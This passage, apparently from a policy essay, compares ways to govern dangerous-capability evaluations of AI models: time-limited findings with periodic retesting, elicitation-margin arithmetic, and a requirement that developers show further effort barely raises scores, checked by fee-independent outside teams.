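A developer can instead treat a low-risk finding as valid for a limited time and test the model again with newer methods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) limits its assessment of AI agents inside four companies to the period from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's regular risk reports also limit how long a finding can go without review, but they don't commit the company to repeating every test.

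Frequent retesting allows a much smaller margin. With the higher slope, a decision that has to hold for three months needs 6 points of margin for new enhancements, while one that has to hold for a year needs 24. But if somebody finds a powerful method the day after a test, the public is exposed until the next test. Customers also suffer if the developer has to restrict a model they have built products around.

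Retesting works only if the developer can still restrict the model, so it doesn't help once the weights are published or stolen. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, it is probably the best way to deal with future methods, because testers can try each one once it exists. The information they need is scattered, since outside researchers publish some methods, users discover others by accident, and only the developer can see how people use the model.

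### A duty to show that more effort yields little

A regulator could also forbid release until the developer shows that further elicitation would barely raise the score. Anthropic moved in this direction in 2024, when it replaced its predefined tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

The rule would have to define "barely", because small gains can add up. Suppose a model scores 40, and a second team spends as much again on the same methods and raises the score to 42. If every doubling of effort adds 2 points, an actor with 100 times the original budget would reach about 53, which is below the danger threshold of 60 but above the one-year trigger of 51.

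The developer pays for the extra testing and any delay, which a small company may not be able to afford. The public still bears the risk from methods the testers didn't try. But if a model's weights will be public, a demanding search before release is worth much more than one afterwards.

The developer is best placed to run this search, since it has the weights, the training records and the engineers who know the model. It also gains if the search finds nothing, so an independent team should try to beat its score, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company. It asks them to judge the report's evidence and reasoning, but doesn't require them to run their own elicitation experiments.
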